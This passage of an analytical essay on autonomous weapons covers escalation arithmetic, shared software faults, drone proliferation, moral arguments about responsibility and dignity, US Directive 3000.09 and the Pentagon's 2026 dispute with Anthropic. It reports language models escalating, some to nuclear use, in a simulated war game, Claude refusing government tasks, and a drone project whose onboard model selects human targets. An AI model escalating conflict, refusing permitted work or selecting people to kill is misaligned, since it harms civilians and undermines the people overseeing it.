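Let $r$ be the average number of shots that automatic weapons fire in reply to each shot. If $r$ is 0.5, one accidental shot leads to about two shots in all, and the exchange ends by itself. If $r$ is 1.5, the first shot and ten rounds of replies add up to about 171 shots. At five seconds per round, this takes 50 seconds, so an officer who needs two minutes to find out what is happening would be too late to prevent it. Designers can lower $r$ by making the weapon stop after a set number of shots until a person restarts it.

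Much of the support for this fear comes from war games. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) found that the speed of machine decisions, the ways they differ from human understanding, and armies' inexperience with such systems could lead to unintended escalation. It recommended playing out more scenarios and evaluating each new system for its potential to escalate conflict.

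Stanford HAI, a university institute, summarises a simulated war game in which five language models made military and diplomatic decisions. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases used nuclear weapons. The result is a reason for caution about automated commanders, although the models are now old. It is weak evidence about weapons such as a ship's automated gun, because choosing a country's strategy is a very different task from firing at a radar contact.

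### One fault in every copy

Shared software can change the pattern of mistakes without changing their average number. If 1,000 drones each have an independent 1 percent chance of attacking wrongly on a given day, they will average ten wrongful attacks a day and rarely make more than 20. If they instead share a fault that has a 1 percent chance each day of making them all attack wrongly, the average is still ten, but there will be 1,000 wrongful attacks on about one day in 100 and none on the other days.

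If a fault shared by many drones caused 1,000 simultaneous attacks, an enemy could easily mistake them for a deliberate offensive and respond in kind. Such a fault can therefore increase the number of engagements as well as the deaths in each. The commander also has less chance to learn from the first error, because the other drones may already be in the air.

Weapons that run the same software share its faults. A clock error left the Patriot battery at Dhahran searching the wrong part of the sky, and the same error would have built up in any battery that ran that software for as long. The error kept the battery from firing, but a similar fault in a weapon that searches for targets might make it attack. An army can limit the damage by launching weapons in small groups, running different software on different weapons and making each weapon shut down after a fixed time, though the case for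 these measures rests on reasoning about how copies of the same weapon fail.

### Spread to armed groups

Armed groups have taken up ordinary drones quickly. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state groups that had used drones in an attack in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. In the Sahel and the Lake Chad Basin, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) document 245 strikes. Four groups there now operate armed drones, and a non-state force has launched a swarm of 25 in the region.

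The Guardian reports that ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in Colombia in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that criminal groups in Mexico carried out 221 drone attacks in five years. Only 27 of those attacks were fatal, and they killed 77 people.

People can steer all these drones, so the figures reflect how fast a cheap weapon spreads rather than how many groups have autonomous drones. Some groups may not need autonomy yet. Groups in the Sahel already control drones through fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect.

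Software may spread faster than hardware, though. The Insider describes a Russian project in which a small team of freelancers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop a swarm of attack drones. According to Anthropic, the onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation with no human involved. The developers claimed state funding, which Anthropic could not verify, and they may have had university ties, so they were better placed than most militias. Anthropic blocked their accounts. It described the project as in development and did not report seeing the weapon in use.

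Schwartz and colleagues argue that cheap drones make rebellions easier to start and wars harder to end. One engineer in Myanmar builds drones for rebels in a cave with a 3-D printer and scavenged parts. Governments also use drones to detect revolts early, and Azerbaijan used them to defeat Armenia quickly. The article relies on cases, and groups also buy drones because a war is already going badly, so it can't show how many wars would have been shorter without them.

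### How autonomous weapons could reduce the fighting

If defenders can find and destroy almost anything that advances, fewer governments are likely to think an invasion worth trying. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests that Ukraine may be evidence of this, because cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in massed armoured attacks. Schwartz and colleagues see the same difficulty in advancing as a cause of long, bloody stalemates. Both can be right, since drones may lower $W$ by discouraging invasions and raise $E$ in the wars that happen anyway.

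Automatic missile defence could also calm a crisis. If a ship's gun stops a missile, there are no dead sailors to avenge. Lin-Greenberg's war games suggest that restraint is easier when no one has died, but they dealt with lost drones, so applying this to intercepted missiles is only an inference. However, a leader who feels safe behind a good defence may take more risks.

Armed drones may also act as a deterrent. In Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that possessing them can change an adversary's behaviour without a strike, because a threat that costs little to carry out is believable. Armed groups can make such threats too. *The drone revolution?* treats the Houthis as an early case of rebels who coerced a state that had intervened against them. Such a threat may keep an outside army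 away or extract concessions from a neighbour that has attacked nobody.

Some of the possible benefits do not need automatic firing. In a paper summarised by Disanto (2016), Michael Horowitz and two colleagues argued that drones could make disputed borders safer by letting states monitor them. Unarmed drones can do this. They thought drones were less likely to affect wars between countries, but the war in Ukraine has since made that judgement out of date.

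Accurate weapons might also replace heavy bombardment. If an army needs one drone for a target that used to take five shells, it causes more explosions only if it attacks more than five times as many targets. Cheap drones make the extra attacks easier to afford, so the benefit depends on commanders using the accuracy to fire less.

### Why a ship's gun differs from a swarm

These mechanisms affect defensive and attacking weapons differently, mainly because different people control how often each one fires.

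| | Ship's gun | Attacking swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Who determines the number of engagements | Mostly the enemy, by sending missiles | The army that launches the swarm |
| What it is meant to hit | A missile with nobody aboard | People, vehicles or buildings |
| Likely automatic reply | Little, so $r$ is close to zero | Fire at launch sites and troops |
| Effect on the decision to fight | Fewer deaths to avenge, but perhaps more confidence | A cheaper attack |
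| A fault in every copy | Danger to aircraft near the ships | Wrongful attacks in many places at once |

Lowering the gun's error rate should usually reduce deaths, because it does not give the crew more missiles to shoot at, but the same improvement in the swarm may encourage its owner to use it more.

The gun's advantage is smaller if the ship is on its way to attack someone. A very effective national missile defence could be destabilising for a different reason. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on relations between nuclear powers depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the forces that could survive a nuclear attack and hit back. If one country believed that another's automatic interceptors could stop its surviving missiles, it might build many more missiles or plan to launch them earlier in a crisis, even though the interceptors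 had never fired at a person.

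## Moral objections that do not depend on casualty counts

Some philosophers would object to autonomous weapons even if an army could show that they kill fewer civilians than soldiers would and that owning them leads to no extra wars. These philosophers think a killing can be wrong because of who decided on it, or why, no matter how many other people survive as a result. Their opponents answer that refusing a safer weapon also leads to deaths, and that whoever refuses it owes the victims a justification.

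### Nobody to blame

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It understands the situation and kills them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow considers who could be blamed when the machine does it.

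1. **The programmers.** They may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, in which case the army took on the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also do things its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
2. **The commander.** An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place, and answers for it if it does. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them. Punishing the officer for the machine's choice would then be unfair.
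3. **The machine.** Blame makes sense only for something we could punish, and punishment requires suffering that other people would take seriously. A machine that could suffer in this way would have the moral standing of a person. Sending it to war in place of soldiers would then spare nobody, because the machine would be a soldier too.

If none of them deserves the blame, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that no one can fairly be held to account for a wrongful killing. Sparrow's other main premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe even our enemies that much respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. There is also a practical reason, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes for which nobody is responsible. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

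Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He accepts that existing fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The aircraft he imagines has something like beliefs and values, and can revise them. A drone that compares camera images with stored examples of tanks has neither, so if it hits a tractor we can ask who tested it and who launched it. The argument also extends beyond autonomous weapons, because Sparrow sees a version of the same problem when a pilot decides to fire but relies on software to identify the target.

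### Commanders, bridges and medicines

Sparrow compares his aircraft to a child soldier, who makes real decisions but doesn't understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think this comparison counts against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Kony and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, much like letting a learner driver take a car out alone. An army that released Sparrow's aircraft would be responsible for the same reason.

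This is convincing where the army should have known that the machine was unfit. A weapon that passes every reasonable test and still kills civilians is a harder case. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for such deaths, but they deny that this makes the weapon impermissible. Engineers build a bridge to a required standard of reliability, called its tolerance level. If a once-in-300-years rainfall brings the bridge down, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere. Likewise, a malaria drug that makes 1 patient in 1,000 hallucinate may still be worth selling. Its maker might owe that patient compensation without having done anything wrong.

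People who cross a bridge benefit from it, though, while civilians in a war zone never agreed to the risk from an enemy's robot. Simpson and Müller therefore don't settle the matter by counting deaths, but adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each start with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
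| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift risk to a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting risk to a minority causes fewer deaths than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before so that others can be safer. Protecting half the population completely leaves everyone safer than before, though unequally. Simpson and Müller argue that a robot can be permissible if it distributes risk in this second way, keeping the attacker's soldiers out of danger and exposing the enemy's civilians to less risk than an all-human army would. The risk to those civilians must also be as low as the technology allows.

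A lower average risk may not satisfy this condition, because shared software can concentrate its mistakes on particular people. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 10 of 10,000 villagers, all of whom face the same risk. Software would wrongly kill only 5, but all 5 would be among the 500 villagers who carry long-handled tools. The risk to those 500 would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which looks much more like shifting risk to a minority. The comparison also assumes that the war would have happened anyway. If a government attacks only because it has robots, the villagers' risk should be compared with their risk in peacetime. Simpson and Müller call this a serious objection and leave it unresolved.

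This reply answers Sparrow's claim that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death. But if it is right, whether the weapon is permissible depends on a comparison with human soldiers that nobody has yet carried out.

Other philosophers try to ensure that someone answers for the deaths. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, relies on the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among ranks. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does. A volunteer has less reason to complain of unfairness than Sparrow's commander. Still, a person can accept punishment without deserving it, and relatives who asked why someone had died would learn only who had agreed to take responsibility.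 The agreement might do more good before the war, because a general who had to make it would probably want to see the weapon's test results.

### Respect for the person killed

In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns objected that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have powers of life and death over people, according to JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). He also said that taking a life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. On this view, someone should deliberate before a person is killed, even if deliberating would not change the outcome. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* finds that fully autonomous weapons would undermine human dignity.

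Much human killing would also fail this test, since a gunner who shells a map square does not deliberate about whoever is there. Heyns could reply that such killing is wrong too, but the objection would then apply to much of modern warfare, not just to autonomous weapons.

Sparrow developed a more detailed version in 2016, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that even in war, whatever we do to people must be aimed at them as persons and express an attitude towards them that they could recognise. Sparing civilians, for instance, acknowledges their right not to be attacked. If a machine chooses whom to kill, it seems that nobody relates to the victim as a person.

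But as Sparrow himself points out, this assumes that the robot does the killing. If the robot is only a tool, the relation holds between the people it kills and the officer who launched it. The officer doesn't know who those people will be, but neither does someone who lays a mine or fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. If those weapons allow enough respect, it is hard to see why an autonomous one does not. Sparrow adds that the comparison might instead make people more uneasy about missiles and mines.

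Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no pain, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow thinks most people today feel that sending a robot to kill human beings treats them like vermin. He argues that this feeling, if widely shared, is enough to make the act disrespectful and to justify a treaty against it. Defenders of the weapons object that a missile kills in the same way whether a robot or a helicopter crew fires it. Sparrow answers that the officer who sends the robot has chosen it, as well as the missile, as the means of killing.

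Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change. Shoppers were reluctant to use self-checkout machines at first, and hardly anyone now thinks that artillery insults the people it kills. Simpson and Müller expect robots to become just as ordinary. This is a prediction, and anti-personnel mines are a counterexample, because armies used them for decades before most states agreed to give them up.

A simpler reply is that, even if villagers' preference for the less deadly weapon falls short of consent, it would be odd to put them in greater danger for the sake of their own dignity. But humiliation that people accept in order to survive is still humiliation. Sparrow's argument also concerns the respect we owe to enemy soldiers, and the reply works less well for them because a more accurate weapon is safer for the villagers but more dangerous for the soldiers it targets.

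### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser grant for the sake of argument that a machine might choose its targets as well as a good soldier. They ask readers to imagine a racist who joins the army of a country with a just cause because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys all the rules and attacks only lawful targets, but most of us would still be troubled by an army that knowingly sent him. They say much the same about a sociopath who follows the rules without caring about the people those rules protect. If we object to these soldiers, their reasons must matter as well as their actions, and a machine can never kill for the right reasons because it has none.

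The sociopath is a better comparison for the machine than the racist is, because the racist has a bad motive and the machine has none. But part of our unease about the sociopath may come from doubt that he will keep obeying the rules when nobody is watching. If we assume the machine will behave well, that doubt disappears, and it isn't clear how much of the unease would remain.

The three philosophers also argue that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a programmed machine could not exercise it. This objection matters a great deal for a robot deciding whether a village is worth attacking, but much less where a simple rule is good enough.

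*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies to both Sparrow and these three philosophers that their arguments rest on an incoherent idea of the machine as something that makes real decisions but bears no responsibility for them. If we regard the machine's outputs as the result of decisions by its designers and users, then those people have reasons, which we can judge as good or bad. A team that programs a weapon to avoid schools because it wants children to live is acting for the right reason, even though it acts long before the weapon fires.

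Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that their objection could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Their own example of landmines shows why they need this concession. An ordinary landmine doesn't choose its victims, so the objection does not apply to it. A smart mine that could recognise and spare civilians would be choosing whom to kill, without the right reasons. They accept that only the smart mine has this fault, but they also count its ability to spare civilians as a moral improvement, and few people would refuse that improvement because the mine lacks the right reasons.

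### The duty to use the safer weapon

Strawser is also known for the "principle of unnecessary risk", which supports the other side. In 2010 he argued that a commander who orders someone to achieve a good aim should not, other things being equal, expose that person to a risk of death that does not help achieve it. He used this principle to defend remotely piloted drones. He and his two co-authors later wrote that they found the parallel argument for autonomous weapons compelling, though they objected to such weapons.

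The principle protects the army's own people, but it does not apply if the safer method violates justice or makes the world worse, and critics say autonomous weapons would do so. The principle is strongest where the enemy hunts drone operators near the front, or where a ship's crew would die waiting for someone to approve a shot.

A similar duty applies to civilians. Suppose an army is going to destroy a rocket launcher in a town, and expects to kill five residents if it uses a human trigger and two if it uses an autonomous weapon. If it chooses the human trigger for moral reasons, about three more people die. The army can't excuse this as a failure to save them, because it does the killing in both cases. Sparrow says that relatives are entitled to an explanation, and the relatives of those three could fairly demand one too. The army's best answer might be that it could have called off the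 attack. The duty to use the safer weapon therefore applies only when the attack is justified.

In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2022, the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that if such weapons could reliably obey the laws of war, we would have strong moral reasons to use them. He says they would save lives and spare soldiers and drone pilots the psychological harm of deciding who dies. They would also relieve young adults of much of the guilt for a country's wars, since responsibility for mistakes would fall on operators or companies, depending on the case. Duncan MacIntosh, another philosopher, argues that using an autonomous weapon would sometimes be morally required, for example when further human supervision after launch would be useless or harmful.

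Riesen counts it as a benefit that these weapons relieve soldiers of guilt, but the same effect worries Sparrow. Relieving a 19-year-old soldier of guilt is clearly good if the guilt moves to the officials and engineers who made the important choices, but if it is shared among so many people that nobody feels it, one of the pressures against careless killing is gone.

### Missiles, tanks and people

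These objections are weak against a gun that shoots down missiles. Its crew can broadly predict what it will fire at, so they and their commanders can be held responsible for switching it on. A missile has nobody aboard to disrespect, and the gun does not have to judge whether anyone deserves to die. The duty to protect the crew still applies in full. Sparrow worded his 2016 definition of an autonomous weapon partly to exclude automatic systems such as Phalanx. It covers only weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why.

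If the gun hits a friendly aircraft by mistake, people die, and somebody has to explain why it was in automatic mode. But this is the familiar kind of responsibility for a dangerous machine, and it creates no gap in accountability.

The objections about respect and reasons apply most clearly to a weapon that searches for people. Defensive use makes little difference, since a sentry gun that shoots whoever crosses a border also selects human beings. Tanks are an awkward middle case, because the software looks for a vehicle but the army knows there is a crew inside. Sparrow's argument from respect applies to that crew however reliably the software identifies tanks.

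### Whether the public would change its mind

Sparrow's argument from convention depends on public opinion, which opponents also cite in legal arguments under a treaty provision called the Martens Clause. Sparrow relied on a survey that found strong hostility to robots that kill. But a survey that asks only whether people approve cannot show whether they object to robots killing at all or to the mistakes they expect robots to make.

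Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country, but the researchers placed only Britain's average, 3.89, below the middle of the scale.

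The researchers also asked whether people objected to lethal autonomy on principle, for instance because machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who objected more strongly gave the automatic defence system lower ratings, but the link was modest, with a standardised coefficient of −0.17, compared with 0.74 for the belief that AI benefits society. The researchers expect objections on principle to matter more for an attacking system. They did not vary how many civilians the system would kill, so their results cannot show how many people would accept a safer weapon.

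In 2016 Michael Horowitz reported that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect American troops. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later tested several reasons for opposition in another experiment with Americans. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity made people more likely to oppose autonomous weapons.

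These results weaken Sparrow's appeal to convention, at least in the United States. Few people would stop regarding the mutilation of corpses as contemptuous if they learned that it shortened wars. But if many people drop their objection to a robot once they hear that it makes fewer mistakes, they were probably worried about the mistakes. Some people do object whatever the results, and Sparrow may have described their feeling correctly. Most of the people surveyed were also far from any fighting, and the nine-country study did not include Ukraine.

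## United States policy and the dispute with AI companies

In the United States, a few senior officials decide whether most new autonomous weapons reach the troops, and Directive 3000.09 lists what they must check. Since January 2026, the Pentagon's leaders have pushed for faster use of artificial intelligence. In March they blacklisted Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

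### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human trigger. Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version explains which levels are appropriate, as the Arms Control Association points out, and Human Rights Watch called the revision a missed chance to clear this up. American delegates have said in Geneva that human judgement can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any tank of a certain model in a certain valley during a set hour may therefore comply, even though nobody approves the individual shots.

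Unless a weapon is exempt, three officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it in operations.

1. **Before development**, the reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the weapon will keep its engagements within the time and area the commander intends, and will otherwise stop or ask the operator for input. The design must also account for risks to "non-targets". Lawyers must have done a preliminary review, and there must be a plan for realistic tests.
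2. **Before fielding**, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. The reviewers now look at test results, including how the weapon performs against an enemy who tries to defeat it. They also check the operators' training, the final legal review, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

The weapon must go through both reviews again if engineers substantially change its algorithms or commanders want to use it against substantially different targets.

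The main exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles. The attack must leave little time or involve too many threats at once, and the weapon must shoot at "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Applied to weapons like those discussed earlier, the rules work out roughly like this:

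| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with a target lock | No | A person has picked the target |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, with a supervisor, firing at missiles | No | Defends a crewed ship |
| Laser firing at drones over a base, with a supervisor | No | Defends a base with people on it |
| Sentry gun that shoots people who approach a base | Yes | People are not materiel |
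| Drone sent to find any tank of one model | Yes | The drone selects the target |

The exemption mostly follows the argument from speed, since it covers the weapons for which waiting is most dangerous. But a crewed aircraft also counts as materiel. The Patriot battery that shot down a US Navy jet in 2003 had an operator and was deployed to stop missiles, so a similar battery would probably be exempt today.

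An exempt weapon still needs a legal review and testing. On paper, the testing requirements apply to every purchasing route, including the fast-track route that worried the Pentagon's testers. Testers must also check that software changes have not damaged critical safety features.

Testers have to show less than the life-saving argument would need. The US Department of Defense counts an engagement as unintended if the weapon hits someone the commander did not mean to attack, or causes unacceptable collateral damage. A farmer whom the software mistakes for a fighter would count. But the department only requires that the risk of such engagements be kept to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. The Directive sets no numerical limit and does not require a comparison with how often soldiers would have made the same mistake.

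If there is an urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not remove the testing requirements or the rule about human judgement. The definition of fielding also weakens the review, because it excludes tests, exercises and experiments. An army could try out a weapon with its troops for months before the second review is required, though using it in combat would presumably count as operational use.

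### What the January 2026 memo changed

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The memo directed the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Human Rights Watch has said that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgement.

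The public text does not support this. It does not mention human judgement or Directive 3000.09, and it cancels no directive. Its classified annex could contain a change, but the public text leaves the Directive in force.

Hegseth's memo could still weaken the Directive in practice. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the under secretary for research and engineering and can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Because the Directive is department policy, the board might claim the power to waive parts of it, including the testing duties that the Directive's own waiver does not cover. The memo doesn't settle which rule would prevail. The board could not waive the law of war or an act of Congress.

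Hegseth also told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. The memo's general position on risk is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That is defensible for software that summarises documents, where a mistake usually does little harm and someone can correct it. But an army that moves too fast with a weapon that selects targets could field many copies with the same flaw.

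Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, a deadline that might conflict with testing. Just to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in that time, testers would have to run about 100 error-free trials a day. They could do that with recorded video, but hardly with live weapons on a range. Most of these models will never be used with weapons, and the Directive's testing requirements still apply to any that are.

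The memo also required officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Under those terms, a supplier could no longer forbid a use that the law permits. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic over whether a supplier could set such limits.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using the company's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In July the company signed a $200 million contract. In September, while the two sides were negotiating over Claude's place on the department's own AI platform, the Pentagon insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans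 and on lethal autonomous warfare.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that present frontier models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, not that such weapons are always wrong. In a statement in late February 2026, he allowed that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence and said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on their reliability. He still refused unrestricted access, which he said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to", as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports. His objection is close to Arkin's position that armies should wait until the machines have been proven. Good enough test results would remove Amodei's objection, but not Sparrow's.

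On 4 March Hegseth notified Anthropic that it was a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label bars a company's products from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. The government had normally reserved it for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

### The Pentagon's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argues that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. After a court ruled for the Pentagon in September, he wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". The principle is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a weapon, but neither can vote out a software company. Planning would also be difficult if each supplier had its own list of forbidden uses.

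Amodei replies that he accepts the military's authority over operations and that his exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The distinction is hard to keep because a ban on one kind of weapon removes one way for commanders to attack a target, even though they still choose the target.

The Pentagon also argues that Claude may be unreliable. Anthropic enforces some of its restrictions by training the model to refuse, and according to the court, Claude had refused tasks from government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation left the department unsure what the model would do in future. A refusal during a missile attack could kill a ship's crew. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges thought it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense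 system" might "fail to engage".

Anthropic says it fears that an AI-controlled weapon will fire at the wrong people, and the Pentagon says it fears that one will not fire at an incoming threat. Engineers can measure both kinds of failure, but neither side has published an error rate for Claude in such a role. The Pentagon's example concerns defence, where a refusal to fire would do the most harm, while Amodei's objection is strongest for weapons that search for targets. An agreement that treated these two uses separately might have narrowed the dispute, though it would not have addressed Michael's point about who decides.

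The parties also describe the restrictions differently. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), published on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, quotes Michael telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two bans in the petition, but he may have meant the company's ordinary terms of service rather than its last offer.

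Even an outright win for either side would not affect most autonomous weapons. A ship's gun follows fixed rules, and a drone that looks for tanks can use a small image classifier, so neither needs a large language model.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. Under the terms the company published, the military may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

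The last condition excludes little by itself, because the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 does not require a human trigger. A weapon that had passed the senior review could choose its own targets and still satisfy the clause. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the standards in force when the parties signed it, so relaxing the directive later would not change the contract's terms. This protects the testing duties but does not add a requirement for a human trigger.

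The technical limit is more restrictive. OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in the cloud, which makes the models hard to use in the weapons that most need autonomy. A weapon with a dependable connection could still use them, and a later contract could allow them to run on devices.

### Two courts, two answers

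Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She wrote that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable reason to think it would sabotage its model. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company.

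On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers products that someone could sabotage or "otherwise manipulate". The majority read "manipulate" broadly enough to include a supplier openly controlling how its model behaves, whatever the supplier's motives. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

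The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports two facts that weaken the Pentagon's case. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited. The court still upheld the designation, finding it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

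The Pentagon had good reason not to buy a product whose limits it disliked. But the designation also stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Henderson objects to that additional restriction, and her objection is compatible with everything Michael says about the chain of command.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three panel rulings that favoured the executive. The designation stands until the court acts. The lawsuits concern speech, procedure and procurement law, so no judge has had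 to decide whether a model is reliable enough to select targets.

### The revision that has not appeared

Michael testified in May 2026 that the Directive "absolutely needs updating". In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg report reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. The deadline would have fallen in early September. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the Directive, but does not require it to tell the public.

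Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a modest update of the definitions. Much of what Michael wants seems possible even without an update. His example of a laser defending a base of sleeping soldiers would be exempt from senior review if an operator supervised it. His 90-second missile scenario is less clear, because interceptors in space may not count as "local defense". If they don't, the Directive would require senior review but not a human trigger.

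In April the Pentagon approved a new version of the military's targeting doctrine but did not publish it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also adds material on reducing civilian harm and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, but leaves the ethical guidelines for others to write.

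A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may be true of the department's newer AI tools, but the Directive does not require it. It is also not true of a Phalanx in automatic mode, unless the official did not count the gun's software as AI.

### Project Agincourt and Congress

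The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 was the first to list autonomy separately, at $13.4 billion. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to supply uncrewed weapons to all the services. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, leads the team setting it up, which is called Project Agincourt after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army.

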